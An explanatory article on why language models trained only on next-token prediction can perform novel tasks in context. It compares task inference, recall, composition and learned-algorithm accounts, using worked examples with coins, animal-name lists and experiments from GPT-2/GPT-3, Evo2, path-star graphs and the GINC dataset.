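# Why language models trained only to predict the next token can perform novel tasks: the competing explanations

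## The puzzle and the main answers to it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting the weights, the numbers inside a large neural network, until the network gives high probability to what people actually wrote in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. They don't specify tasks such as translation or arithmetic in this procedure. Yet the trained model can often do such a task when a user describes it or provides a few solved examples, sometimes in a form that the collection does not contain. Researchers have offered several explanations. Some of them conflict, and some only appear to because they answer different questions.

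### Predicting the next token

Models work in tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, a model from the company OpenAI. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on to the end, so a model that can put a probability on the next token can put one on any text at all. Next-token prediction means training a model to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

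loss = average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The average covers all the training text. Suppose a web page contains the list "dog anjing, cat kucing, elephant gajah", which pairs English animal names with Indonesian ones, and that each word is one token. If the model gives "gajah" a probability of 0.5 after processing the list through "elephant", that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61, and at 0.99 only 0.01. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average.

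GPT-2 and most of its successors are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. At each position in the text, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance and mixes in information from them according to those scores. The scores depend on the text, so the examples in a prompt can change how the model processes what follows without changing its weights.

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. The chat assistants most people use are base models that developers have trained further with example instructions and rewards for good answers. An assistant's skill at a task is therefore not enough to show that next-token prediction produced that skill.

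The prompt is the text a user gives the trained model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls a prompt zero-shot if it contains no solved examples of the task, one-shot if it contains one, and few-shot if it contains a few. For example, "Indonesian for elephant:" is a zero-shot prompt, and "dog anjing, cat kucing, elephant" is a few-shot prompt.

A model learns in context when it does better at a task because of what its prompt contains, while its weights stay the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, write the model as a function F_θ(D, Q) with weights θ, which takes demonstrations D and a query Q and returns an answer. Since θ is the same whether D holds forty examples or none, any gain from adding examples must come from how the model processes the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term "in-context learning"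 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, said in a footnote that they meant to stay neutral on whether a model learns new tasks from the prompt or only recognises patterns from training.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

In the late 2010s, people normally built systems for translation or question answering by fine-tuning a trained network, which means training it further on labelled examples of that one task. This took at least thousands of examples, and often hundreds of thousands. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model the company had trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

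Radford's team tested GPT-2 on tasks for which it had not been fine-tuned. One was CoQA, a set of passages with conversations about them. The researchers gave GPT-2 a passage, the conversation so far and the characters "A:", and took the text it generated next as the answer. It scored 55 on F1, which measures overlap with reference answers, while people score about 89. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, all trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. The performance was shallower than the score suggests, since GPT-2 often answered "who" questions with just any name from the passage.

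GPT-2 did worse at translating from French, but that result was more surprising. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system without parallel texts scored 33.5. But the team had deliberately filtered non-English pages out of the training text, and a later search found only about 10 megabytes of French in it. To get summaries, the team put "TL;DR:" after a news article. The results barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but without the hint the score dropped by 6.4 points, so a few characters of text could get the model to attempt a task even when it did the task badly.

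GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues systematically compared its performance with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and several (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Accuracy rose far more on a puzzle they devised because web text seemed unlikely to contain it. The task was to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and accuracy was 8.26% with no example, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with a hundred. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, such performance with few or no examples was surprising, and GPT-2 had mostly lacked it.

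Examples did not help GPT-3 on every task. Its accuracy at restoring words spelled backwards stayed below 1%, even with a hundred examples, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Later models have far exceeded these scores. The experiments still matter to the debate because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models at the time, so the results cannot be due to any training after next-token prediction.

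### How new is a novel task?

A novel task is one that the training text does not contain, but how novel it is depends on what is missing. The animal list can illustrate four grades of novelty, starting with a version that contains nothing new.

| What is new | Prompt | Fitting continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | dog anjing, cat kucing, elephant | gajah |
| The instance | dog anjing, cat kucing, pangolin | trenggiling |
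| The combination of steps | dog GNIJNA, cat GNICUK, elephant | HAJAG |
| The rule | dog anjing-mo, cat kucing-mo, elephant gajah-ti, horse kuda-ti, mouse | tikus-mo |
| The domain | vosk tarim, vosk-vosk tarimu, lunt ebrak, lunt-lunt | ebraku |

The pangolin is a new instance of a familiar task, translating animal names, if no training document pairs "pangolin" with "trenggiling". Each word may still appear many times in text in its own language. To produce "HAJAG", a model has to translate a word, reverse its spelling and capitalise it. Web text contains many examples of each operation, but presumably very few of all three in sequence.

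The rule for the endings "-mo" and "-ti" is itself new. Small animals take "-mo" and large ones take "-ti", a convention that exists in no language, so only the examples can supply it. The four examples don't quite settle the rule, because they also fit a rival rule in which "-mo" follows words ending in "-ng". The rival rule gives "tikus-ti" instead of "tikus-mo". Adding the pair "ant semut-mo" would rule it out.

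In the last row, both columns contain invented words with no known meaning, but a reader can still work out that doubling the word on the left corresponds to adding "-u" on the right. Probably no domain is new in every respect. Even here, a model could draw on Indonesian, which forms plurals by doubling the noun ("anjing-anjing" means "dogs").

Brown and colleagues described a similar scale for GPT-3, from test items much like the training text, through known tasks in an unfamiliar format, to skills learned entirely from scratch. They thought word-scrambling puzzles and using nonsense words were the most likely cases of learning from scratch. The nonsense-word task seems a weaker case. Given a definition of "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence with the past tense "screeghed". This was a familiar task with a new verb, because the training text already included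 English sentences and past tenses. The scrambling puzzles are better candidates, though the researchers could not confirm that the training text contained none of them.

### Three questions under one "why"

Someone who asks why a model continues the animal list with "gajah" may want to know why training rewards the ability. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that really came next, and in text that contains such lists, a model can do this by adapting to them instead of ignoring them. Radford's team conjectured, for instance, that ordinary text already contains demonstrations of many tasks.

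A separate question is what computation the trained model performs when it processes the prompt. To answer it, researchers have to find which attention operations carry information from "kucing" to the position where "gajah" should appear, and check what happens when they disable those operations.

A third question is which features of the training data produced the ability. Candidates include the number of different tasks in the text and the frequency of particular words. Researchers can find out by training several models on deliberately different data and comparing them.

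The three are easy to confuse. A proof that the best possible predictor would infer the task from the list does not show that GPT-3 contains anything resembling that inference. The discovery of a copying circuit does not refute the proof either, since the circuit might be how the network approximates the inference. Zhou and colleagues list about fifty studies in their survey, and they group accounts based on Bayesian inference with accounts based on induction heads under the single heading of theory. Bayesian inference reasons from evidence to its probable source. Induction heads are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Both accounts could be true of the same model, though they can look like rival theories.

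### Four answers and what each predicts

The explanations that follow imply different predictions about when a model will succeed, but more than one can apply to the same prompt. For example, a model might recall "tikus" from memory and infer "-mo" from the examples.

The view known as task inference holds that the model uses the prompt to infer which of the tasks it learned in training it should perform. The examples identify the task but don't teach the model how to do it, so wrong labels should do little harm. In "dog kucing, cat gajah, elephant anjing, mouse", each of the first three English words is paired with the Indonesian word for a different animal. The vocabulary and layout still point to English–Indonesian translation, so the model should continue with "tikus". The model should fail at tasks it didn't learn in training, however many examples the prompt supplies, so the choice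 between "-mo" and "-ti" should remain no better than guessing.

*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between recognising a skill and learning one, and discusses a test it credits to Pan (2023). The experimenter shuffles the labels in the examples and scores the model against the correct labels. Unchanged accuracy suggests recognition, while a drop suggests that the model learned from the shuffled examples. A drop is weaker evidence, because the model might simply do worse on a prompt that resembles garbled text. Checking whether its wrong answers are the ones the shuffled examples imply helps to separate these explanations.

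One explanation is recall, in which the model responds from stored text, or stored statistics of text, that resemble the prompt. If this is right, the model should do better on material that is more common in its training text, getting "gajah" right more often than "trenggiling" even though the two translations are equally simple. Brown and colleagues looked for recall in GPT-3's arithmetic. With a few-shot prompt, the model got 80.2% of 2,000 three-digit additions right. A search of the training text for the same problems, in two written forms, found only 17, so stored answers to those exact problems cannot account for the score. The model also often made mistakes by failing to carry a 1, which would not be expected if it were looking up stored answers. Looser kinds of recall remain possible, since the search would have missed sums set out in columns and did not measure how often the numbers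 themselves occur.

Composition is the view that a model combines operations known from training into a sequence or mixture that the training text does not contain. It predicts that the model will succeed when it knows the parts, but less often as parts are added, so "gajah" should be easier than "GAJAH", and "GAJAH" easier than "HAJAG". The test works only if the model can do each part alone. GPT-3 could not reverse words, so we could not infer from a failure on "HAJAG" whether it can combine operations. Weak multiplication may also explain much of GPT-3's drop from 100% on two-digit addition to 21.3% on combined problems such as 9*(7+5). The last step of that problem is 9*12, and GPT-3 scored only 29.2% on two-digit multiplication alone.

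The most ambitious answer is that the model acquired a learning algorithm in training, which it runs on the prompt to fit a new rule to the examples there. Such a model should follow unfamiliar labels like "-mo" and "-ti", and reversed ones too. Given "ant large, mouse large, elephant small, whale", it should continue with "small", whereas a model that only recognises the familiar task of judging size should continue with "large". The error of a model that learns from the prompt should also keep falling as examples accumulate, because each new pair eliminates other possible rules, as "ant semut-mo" did. Transformers can in principle learn to do this. However, Mao and colleagues caution that most of the supporting experiments use networks with fewer than six layers, trained directly on fitting functions to examples instead of on ordinary text.

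GPT-3's rise from 8.26% to 67.2% on the symbol puzzle looks like the falling error expected from a learning algorithm, and Brown's team concluded that the model seemed to learn the task from the prompt. Task inference also predicts a rise, at least at first, because a few examples make it clearer which task the user means. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The examples showed that the answer had to be exactly one word, which a single example apparently did not make clear, but they probably didn't teach the model how passages end. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep adding examples after the task is clear and see whether accuracy levels off or keeps rising.

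## Why predicting text rewards adapting to the context

According to the usual explanation, next-token prediction encourages a model to identify tasks and learn from examples because the training text is varied. A web collection mixes recipes, court judgments, computer code and bilingual word lists, and each kind of document continues differently. The opening of a document usually gives evidence of its kind. A predictor that uses this evidence has a lower loss than one that ignores it, so training favours networks that adapt to the context.

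The argument requires that text come from varied sources and that the early part of a document help predict the rest. Web text very likely meets both conditions. It is less obvious that training will find a network that uses the earlier text well, even if such a network would have the lowest loss.

### Two coins

Suppose each training document is a series of tosses of a single coin. In half the documents the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, in the other half with probability 0.1, and the documents are not labeled by coin. Heads and tails are equally common overall, so a predictor that ignores earlier tosses can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then 1 bit per toss, using base-2 logarithms.

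A better predictor uses the tosses so far. If the first toss is heads, the document is nine times as likely to come from the 0.9 coin as from the 0.1 coin, so the probability of the 0.9 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of heads on the second toss is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected loss is

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.68 bits

The same holds, with the coins swapped, if the first toss is tails. In 82% of documents the second toss matches the first. The identity of the coin is then almost certain, and the expected loss on the third toss is 0.50 bits. In the other 18%, the one head and one tail favor neither coin, so the expected loss is back to 1 bit. The average is 0.82 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.59 bits.

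| Expected loss in bits | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring earlier tosses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Using only the last toss | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Using all earlier tosses | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The limit of 0.47 bits is the randomness that remains even when the coin's bias is known. The model's weights stay the same from the first toss to the last, so the whole decline comes from one fixed rule for turning tosses into probabilities. Training rewards that rule because it cuts the loss on a long document by more than half.

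### The loss at each position

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, gave the argument a general form. They split the expected loss on a document of L tokens into one term for each position:

expected loss = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_L

Here c_ℓ is the average of −log p(token ℓ | tokens 1 to ℓ − 1). No model can get c_ℓ below h_ℓ, the uncertainty about token ℓ that remains when the preceding tokens and the true probabilities are known. A model reaches h_ℓ only if its probabilities match the true ones. A model that minimises the total must therefore reach the minimum at every position. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, h_ℓ can't rise as ℓ grows, because extra context can't increase uncertainty on average. The loss of a well-trained model must then fall or stay level along the document.

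Riechers and colleagues count this decrease as in-context learning. Their definition is broad enough to include both translating from examples and giving "Potter" a higher probability once "Harry" has appeared.

How far the loss falls depends on the data. For a single biased coin it doesn't fall, because earlier tosses don't help predict later ones. For a source that never produces two 1s in a row, it falls after one token and then stays flat. The loss can keep falling for much longer when the data mix separate sources, so that no single document is representative of the whole. Such data are called non-ergodic, and the two coins are a small example.

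The researchers trained small networks on artificial sources and compared the loss at each position with the predicted curve. In one experiment, half the documents contained "Mr. Dursley" among filler words and the other half contained "Mr. Wonka". After the first name appeared, a trained transformer confidently predicted the same name after the next "Mr." During training, its loss showed the bump that other researchers have associated with the formation of induction heads. A recurrent network, which processes text through a running summary and cannot form induction heads, ended with nearly the same loss as the transformer at each position. Training on prediction rewarded both networks for adapting to the context, but they must have adapted by different means.

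In another experiment, the documents came from many coins with evenly spaced biases. The theory predicts that when there are very many coins, the avoidable part of the loss, averaged over the coins, shrinks roughly as 1/(2ℓ), so it halves each time the number of tosses doubles. The trained transformers' loss closely followed this prediction. The researchers also tested the transformers on the fair coin alone, one of the coins in the mixture. The loss rose at first, because a few early heads or tails suggested a biased coin, and later fell. How well a model adapts to one source therefore depends on which other sources were in its training data.

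### Tasks in ordinary text

The argument covers translation or question answering only if ordinary text contains those tasks, as Radford's team conjectured it does. They expected a large enough model to learn to perform the tasks because performing them helps it predict the text. A writer who quotes a French proverb and then explains it in English has produced a translation, though nobody labelled it as one. Glossaries, quiz pages and commented code contain other unlabelled tasks.

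The conjecture goes beyond the coin example, as the animal list shows. To give "gajah" a high probability, a network has to use the earlier pairs to identify the list as English–Indonesian, and it also has to have the Indonesian word for elephant. The coin example covers only the identification, since the predictor already has the correct probabilities for both coins. This is why the argument fits naturally with Bayesian inference over known tasks.

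### Compression and simple explanations

Compression is another way to describe the same pressure. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor by giving shorter codes to more probable text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length of the compressed text as the sum of −log₂ p(next token | preceding tokens), which is the training loss measured in bits and added up instead of averaged. In the coin example, 100 tosses take about 48 bits. About 47 of them would be needed even if the coin were known, and the remaining bit is exactly enough to identify which of the two equally likely coins was tossed.

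*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues, tested this on data unlike ordinary text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, which were designed for images and audio, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which anyone decompressing the files would also need. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, so much of this compression probably came from patterns it picked up from the image or recording in its context.

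The paper also argues that a model that compresses well generalises well. The exact link between compression and loss isn't enough to prove this, because the two are the same quantity. The argument also needs a step from short codes to general rules.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, supplied one. They start from prequential coding, a way of compressing a dataset with a learning method. The learning method fits a model to the first item, and this model encodes the second item. The method then refits the model to the first two items to encode the third, and so on:

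total length = sum of −log₂ p(item i + 1 | model fitted to items 1 to i)

A learning method that finds the right rule after a few items needs few bits to encode the rest. Simple rules can usually be found from fewer items, so the total number of bits tends to be small when a simple rule fits the data.

In a transformer, the weights act as the learning method, and the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing the context) act as the fitted model. The total length is then exactly the next-token loss. Training on many different datasets therefore selects weights that let the model find simple, accurate explanations quickly. In the list with "-mo" and "-ti", a lookup table with entries for dog, cat, elephant and horse fits all four examples but has no entry for "mouse", while a rule about size covers "mouse" too. Training favors the rule because the loss measures the prediction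 for "mouse", not the fit to the first four examples.

Elmoznino's team trained networks on artificial tasks, including noisy straight lines, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They report that the networks generalised far better than methods that only minimise error on the available examples. The networks could also underfit, missing patterns that the examples supported, and fail on tasks unlike those in training. The failure on unfamiliar tasks suggests that what counts as simple depends on the training data. Training rewards short codes for the datasets it contains, so a rule that is simple to a mathematician may require a long code from a network that has never encountered anything like it.

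### Beliefs about the source inside a network

These arguments describe what a good predictor would do. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for signs of it inside trained transformers. They used artificial sources with hidden states that determined which tokens could come next. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. The best predictor updates this list after each token. For each possible next state, it multiplies the old probability of each current state by the chance that the current state would produce the observed token and move to that next state, then adds up the results. It then rescales the totals to sum to 1.

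One of their illustrations is a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After "01", the random bit must come next, followed by a 0. After "10", the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is 0 with a probability of only 0.25. The two contexts give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after, so a predictor with no other record of the past must distinguish them or lose accuracy one token later. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it is less obvious that it must store the difference.

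The researchers trained a transformer on the output of a source with three hidden states. They chose this source because the possible beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal when plotted. When they used linear regression to look for these beliefs in the network's 64-dimensional activations, they found the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, which showed that the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

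A different source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about this source's state, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's activations closely tracked distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and tracked distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information about later tokens, although every term in its loss concerned only the next one. For this source, the researchers could read the beliefs only by combining activations from all the layers. Shai and colleagues also cite later work by Keenan Pepper that found similar patterns in recurrent networks.

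This is good evidence that prediction can produce an internal record of the source, but the sources tested had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full set of beliefs about natural language would not fit in a model's activations, so a language model would have to compress it. The experiments also did not show that the networks use these representations to update their beliefs.

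Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, measured how close transformers come to the best possible predictions. They trained four sizes of transformer on sequences from about 12,000 related artificial sources, for which they could calculate the best prediction exactly. The transformers matched it at the start of a sequence, did worse after a few tokens, when many sources still fitted the context, and improved again as the context grew. The dip was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that weighing many possible sources takes more computation than the fixed amount a transformer spends on each token. A prompt with a few examples is often ambiguous in this way, so the best possible predictions may be a poor guide to how a real model handles it.

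### A model trained only on DNA

If prediction on varied data is enough to produce in-context learning, human language should not be essential. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. The largest has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. They compared Evo2 with base models from Qwen3, a family of language models.

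The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. One rule flips every bit and then sets the first four to 0, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. For Evo2, they replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters and used a third to separate the examples. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, that example reads ACACCCAA followed by AAAAAACC. Qwen3 received the same examples written with randomly chosen digits. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 examples and a new input, and an answer counted as correct only if all eight positions were right.

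For both families, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model almost 35%. The baseline, always guessing the most common output in the prompt, did not improve with more examples. Evo2 scored well below that baseline with one example, but its largest model scored significantly above it from 16 examples onwards, which required its answer to depend on the new input.

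Qwen3's performance depended on the format, which was deliberately strange, so Evo2's lead doesn't show that DNA is better training for this than text. Qwen3 easily learned to copy a string when the researchers used arrows and line breaks. Its accuracy jumped when they wrote the strings with actual 0s and 1s, presumably because its training text contained many similar exercises. The scores for individual rules are also rough because each rule had only eight trials. On flipping every bit, Evo2 got five of the eight right (62.5%) and Qwen3 got none.

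The experiment is evidence against the idea that in-context learning requires some special property of human language, but it doesn't show that any kind of data would produce it. DNA is full of repeated sequences, some with small changes, and Evo2 was best at copying and making local changes. On rules where all eight input bits mattered, its accuracy was only about 20%.

### Low loss from shallow patterns

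Training rewards a model for using the context, but the model can earn much of that reward without identifying the source. In the coin example, a predictor that uses only the last toss, without keeping track of which coin is in use, gives a probability of 0.82 to a repeat. Its loss averages 0.68 bits per toss after the first, which achieves 60% of the greatest possible saving. In real text, common words, fixed phrases and the topic of the last few sentences may offer similar shortcuts.

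The loss also gives little weight to rare tasks. Raising the probability of "gajah" from 0.01 to 0.5 reduces the loss on that token by 3.9 nats, but if such a word occurs once in a thousand tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.004. A model could therefore have a fairly low average loss and still be unable to translate, so the loss is a weak test of any particular ability. Over trillions of tokens, however, training may eventually teach the model even abilities that reduce the average loss only slightly.

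### The path-star puzzle

A harder problem for the argument is that training may not find the best predictor even when the task is simple and every training example is about it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms extend from a central point. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm. The model must write out the path from the centre to that end.

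Suppose a graph has two arms, 7→3→9 and 7→5→2. The prompt contains the links 5→2, 7→3, 3→9 and 7→5, and the task is to find the path from 7 to 2. The easy method is to work backwards from 2. The only link to 2 comes from 5, and the only link to 5 comes from 7, so the path is 7, 5, 2.

During training, however, the model receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. When it predicts the 2, it already has the 5, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 5. This shortcut works for every step except the one out of the centre, where several links start with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

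Once the network has learned the shortcut, only the first step still trains it to work backwards, and that step gives almost no guidance. The network gets the first step right only if it can trace the whole arm back from the end, and a method with one faulty stage does no better than one with every stage wrong. With ten candidate operations for each of five stages, the network would have to find one combination among 100,000.

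The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks got every training example right, but on the test graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random, about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. Starting from pre-trained GPT-2 did not solve the problem. When the researchers placed a network on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, as expected if it had learned the shortcut.

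Changing the training confirmed the diagnosis. Even networks trained from scratch could learn the path when they had to write it backwards, from the end to the centre. The researchers also hid the correct earlier tokens, so that a network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks couldn't even fit the training examples. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also calls this method's results inconsistent.

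The failure doesn't contradict the result of Riechers' team. A next-token predictor that solves the puzzle exists and would have a lower loss, but training didn't reach it. The failure comes from combining next-token prediction with an order of writing that puts the hardest decision first. The backward version uses the same objective without failing. The experiment also doesn't show that current assistants can't plan, because a model that writes out its working before answering can trace the arm backwards in that working.

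Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks can solve a version in which the graph is not in the prompt. They trained each network to memorise every link, in both directions, in a single graph of up to 50,000 points. They also trained it on the paths for 75% of the arms and tested it on the rest. The networks chose the right first step on these arms with up to 100% accuracy, even when trained on only the first step of each path. Points on the same arm had similar internal representations, so the network could pick the first point whose representation was most similar to that of the arm's end, instead of tracing every link.

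The original version still fails, even on tiny graphs. It is more relevant to novel tasks, because a new problem appears in the prompt and training has not organised it in the network's weights.

### Sources the training data did not contain

Riechers and colleagues limit their result to contexts like those in the training data. Even a well-trained predictor may adapt badly to a source unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the best two-coin predictor receives tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. It soon settles on the 0.9 coin, and its loss tends to 0.79 bits, close to the lowest possible 0.72. If the coin is fair, the predictor keeps becoming confident in one of the two biased coins, and its loss tends to 1.74 bits. Its loss would have been only 1 bit if it had ignored the tosses.

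In language, many prompts are so unusual that nothing like them occurs in training. A model's answers to these prompts never affected its training loss, so a low loss doesn't determine what those answers will be. Riechers and colleagues point out that a mechanism such as an induction head might still work on them, since it can copy pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, but they leave this question to future work.

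The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a model to recognise an English–Indonesian list and continue it, if such lists were common enough to matter during training. It gives much less reason to expect "HAJAG", which requires a combination of steps that the training text may not contain. Two networks could have the same training loss even if one wrote "HAJAG" and the other wrote "GAJAH".

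## Working out which known task the prompt calls for

A predictor trained on two kinds of coin can infer from a few tosses which kind produced them. The task-inference explanation holds that a language model similarly infers from a prompt which known task it calls for. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, modeled this idea mathematically and worked out conditions under which the inference succeeds.

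### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues assume that each training document is generated from a hidden concept, which is drawn at random and governs how one token leads to the next. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A predictor has to infer the concept to do well over several sentences.

Given a prompt, the best predictor averages over the concepts:

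p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the last factor is proportional to the concept's prior probability (how common it was in training) times the probability that the concept would generate the prompt.

Suppose a model has only two concepts, "continue a word list" with a prior of 0.99 and "give the opposite" with a prior of 0.01. The prompt is "hot cold, tall short, early". The odds of "give the opposite" start at 1 to 99, and each pair of opposites multiplies them by ten because it is ten times more likely under that concept. Suppose also that the probability of "late" as the next word is 0.9 under "give the opposite" and 0.05 under "continue a word list".

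| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "give the opposite" | 1 : 99 | 10 : 99 | 100 : 99 | 1,000 : 99 | 10,000 : 99 |
| Probability of "give the opposite" | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Probability of "late" | 6% | 13% | 48% | 82% | 89% |

The model is equally good at opposites in every column. Only the weight on that task changes, but judging from its outputs, the model appears to learn the task between the first example and the third. The probability of "late" then levels off just below 90%, because more examples can't improve a skill the model already learned in training.

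A concept with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how many times it is multiplied by ten. Xie and colleagues therefore have to assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the training text. The "-mo" and "-ti" endings lie outside that family if it contains only conventions that someone has used in writing.

### Why an unnatural prompt can still work

Few-shot prompts don't look like ordinary documents. One of the paper's examples lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", where the right continuation is "Polish". In a biography, "German" would be followed by an occupation, not another person's name. Each transition between examples is therefore improbable under the concept they illustrate, and could count as evidence against it.

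The researchers' answer is a condition they call distinguishability. For every rival concept θ, the evidence inside an example must outweigh the possible damage at the joins:

KL₁(θ* ‖ θ) + KL₂(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KL_k(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the prompt's concept and k is the number of tokens in an example. KL_j, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much higher the log probability of token j is on average under θ* than under θ. The terms on the right are upper bounds on how much the start of an example and the delimiter (the token between examples, such as a line break) can mislead the predictor.

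In the word-pair prompt, each example favours "give the opposite" by a factor of ten, or 2.3 in natural logarithms. If each join can subtract up to 1 from this, an example still adds at least 1.3, which multiplies the odds by at least about 3.7. "Give the opposite" then needs at most four examples to overtake its rival, instead of two. If each join can subtract 3, the condition fails and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

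When the condition holds for all rivals, the predictor's most probable answer approaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. Some rivals may be too similar to θ* to satisfy it, but they also give similar answers. Under some further assumptions, the extra error in that case shrinks roughly as 1/k.

Both results imply that longer examples should help, even when only the inputs are longer. The researchers tested this with GPT-3 on short passages from LAMBADA, the last-word test. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the short examples to match that length gave 69.6%. Accuracy rose with longer examples, as predicted, but a difference of about one point is weak support.

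### Five concepts in an artificial language

The concepts in a web collection are hard to identify, so Xie and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew every concept. In GINC, short for Generative IN-Context learning dataset, each token stands for an entity and one of its properties, much as "German" stands for Einstein and nationality. The tokens come from a table of ten entities and ten properties. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the property changes, and a concept is the table of transition probabilities for those changes. GINC has five concepts, and each of its 1,000 training documents follows one of them for about 10,000 tokens.

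The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) to predict the next token in these documents, then tested the models on prompts with up to 64 examples, each three to ten tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, although no training document had the form of a prompt.

Three changes to the experiment removed the effect in a four-layer transformer. When all documents followed a single concept, additional examples made no difference. The network also failed when it was trained on random transitions, which included every pair of tokens but no consistent concepts. It failed again when the prompts came from five new concepts, as the theory predicts. But training on only five concepts does little to make a network learn anything more general than those five, so a network trained on thousands may not fail in this way.

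The networks' scores also bear on how much a low loss can explain. These are the results for the smallest vocabulary, 50 tokens, with 64 examples of ten tokens each:

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly less well than the two larger transformers but handled prompts much better. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because its design resembles the sources that generated the data. The theory assumes a network that matches the training distribution exactly, and none of these networks did. Prompts are rare sequences, so a network's loss on ordinary documents is a poor guide to how well it handles them. Reordering four examples in a prompt changed the four-layer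 transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

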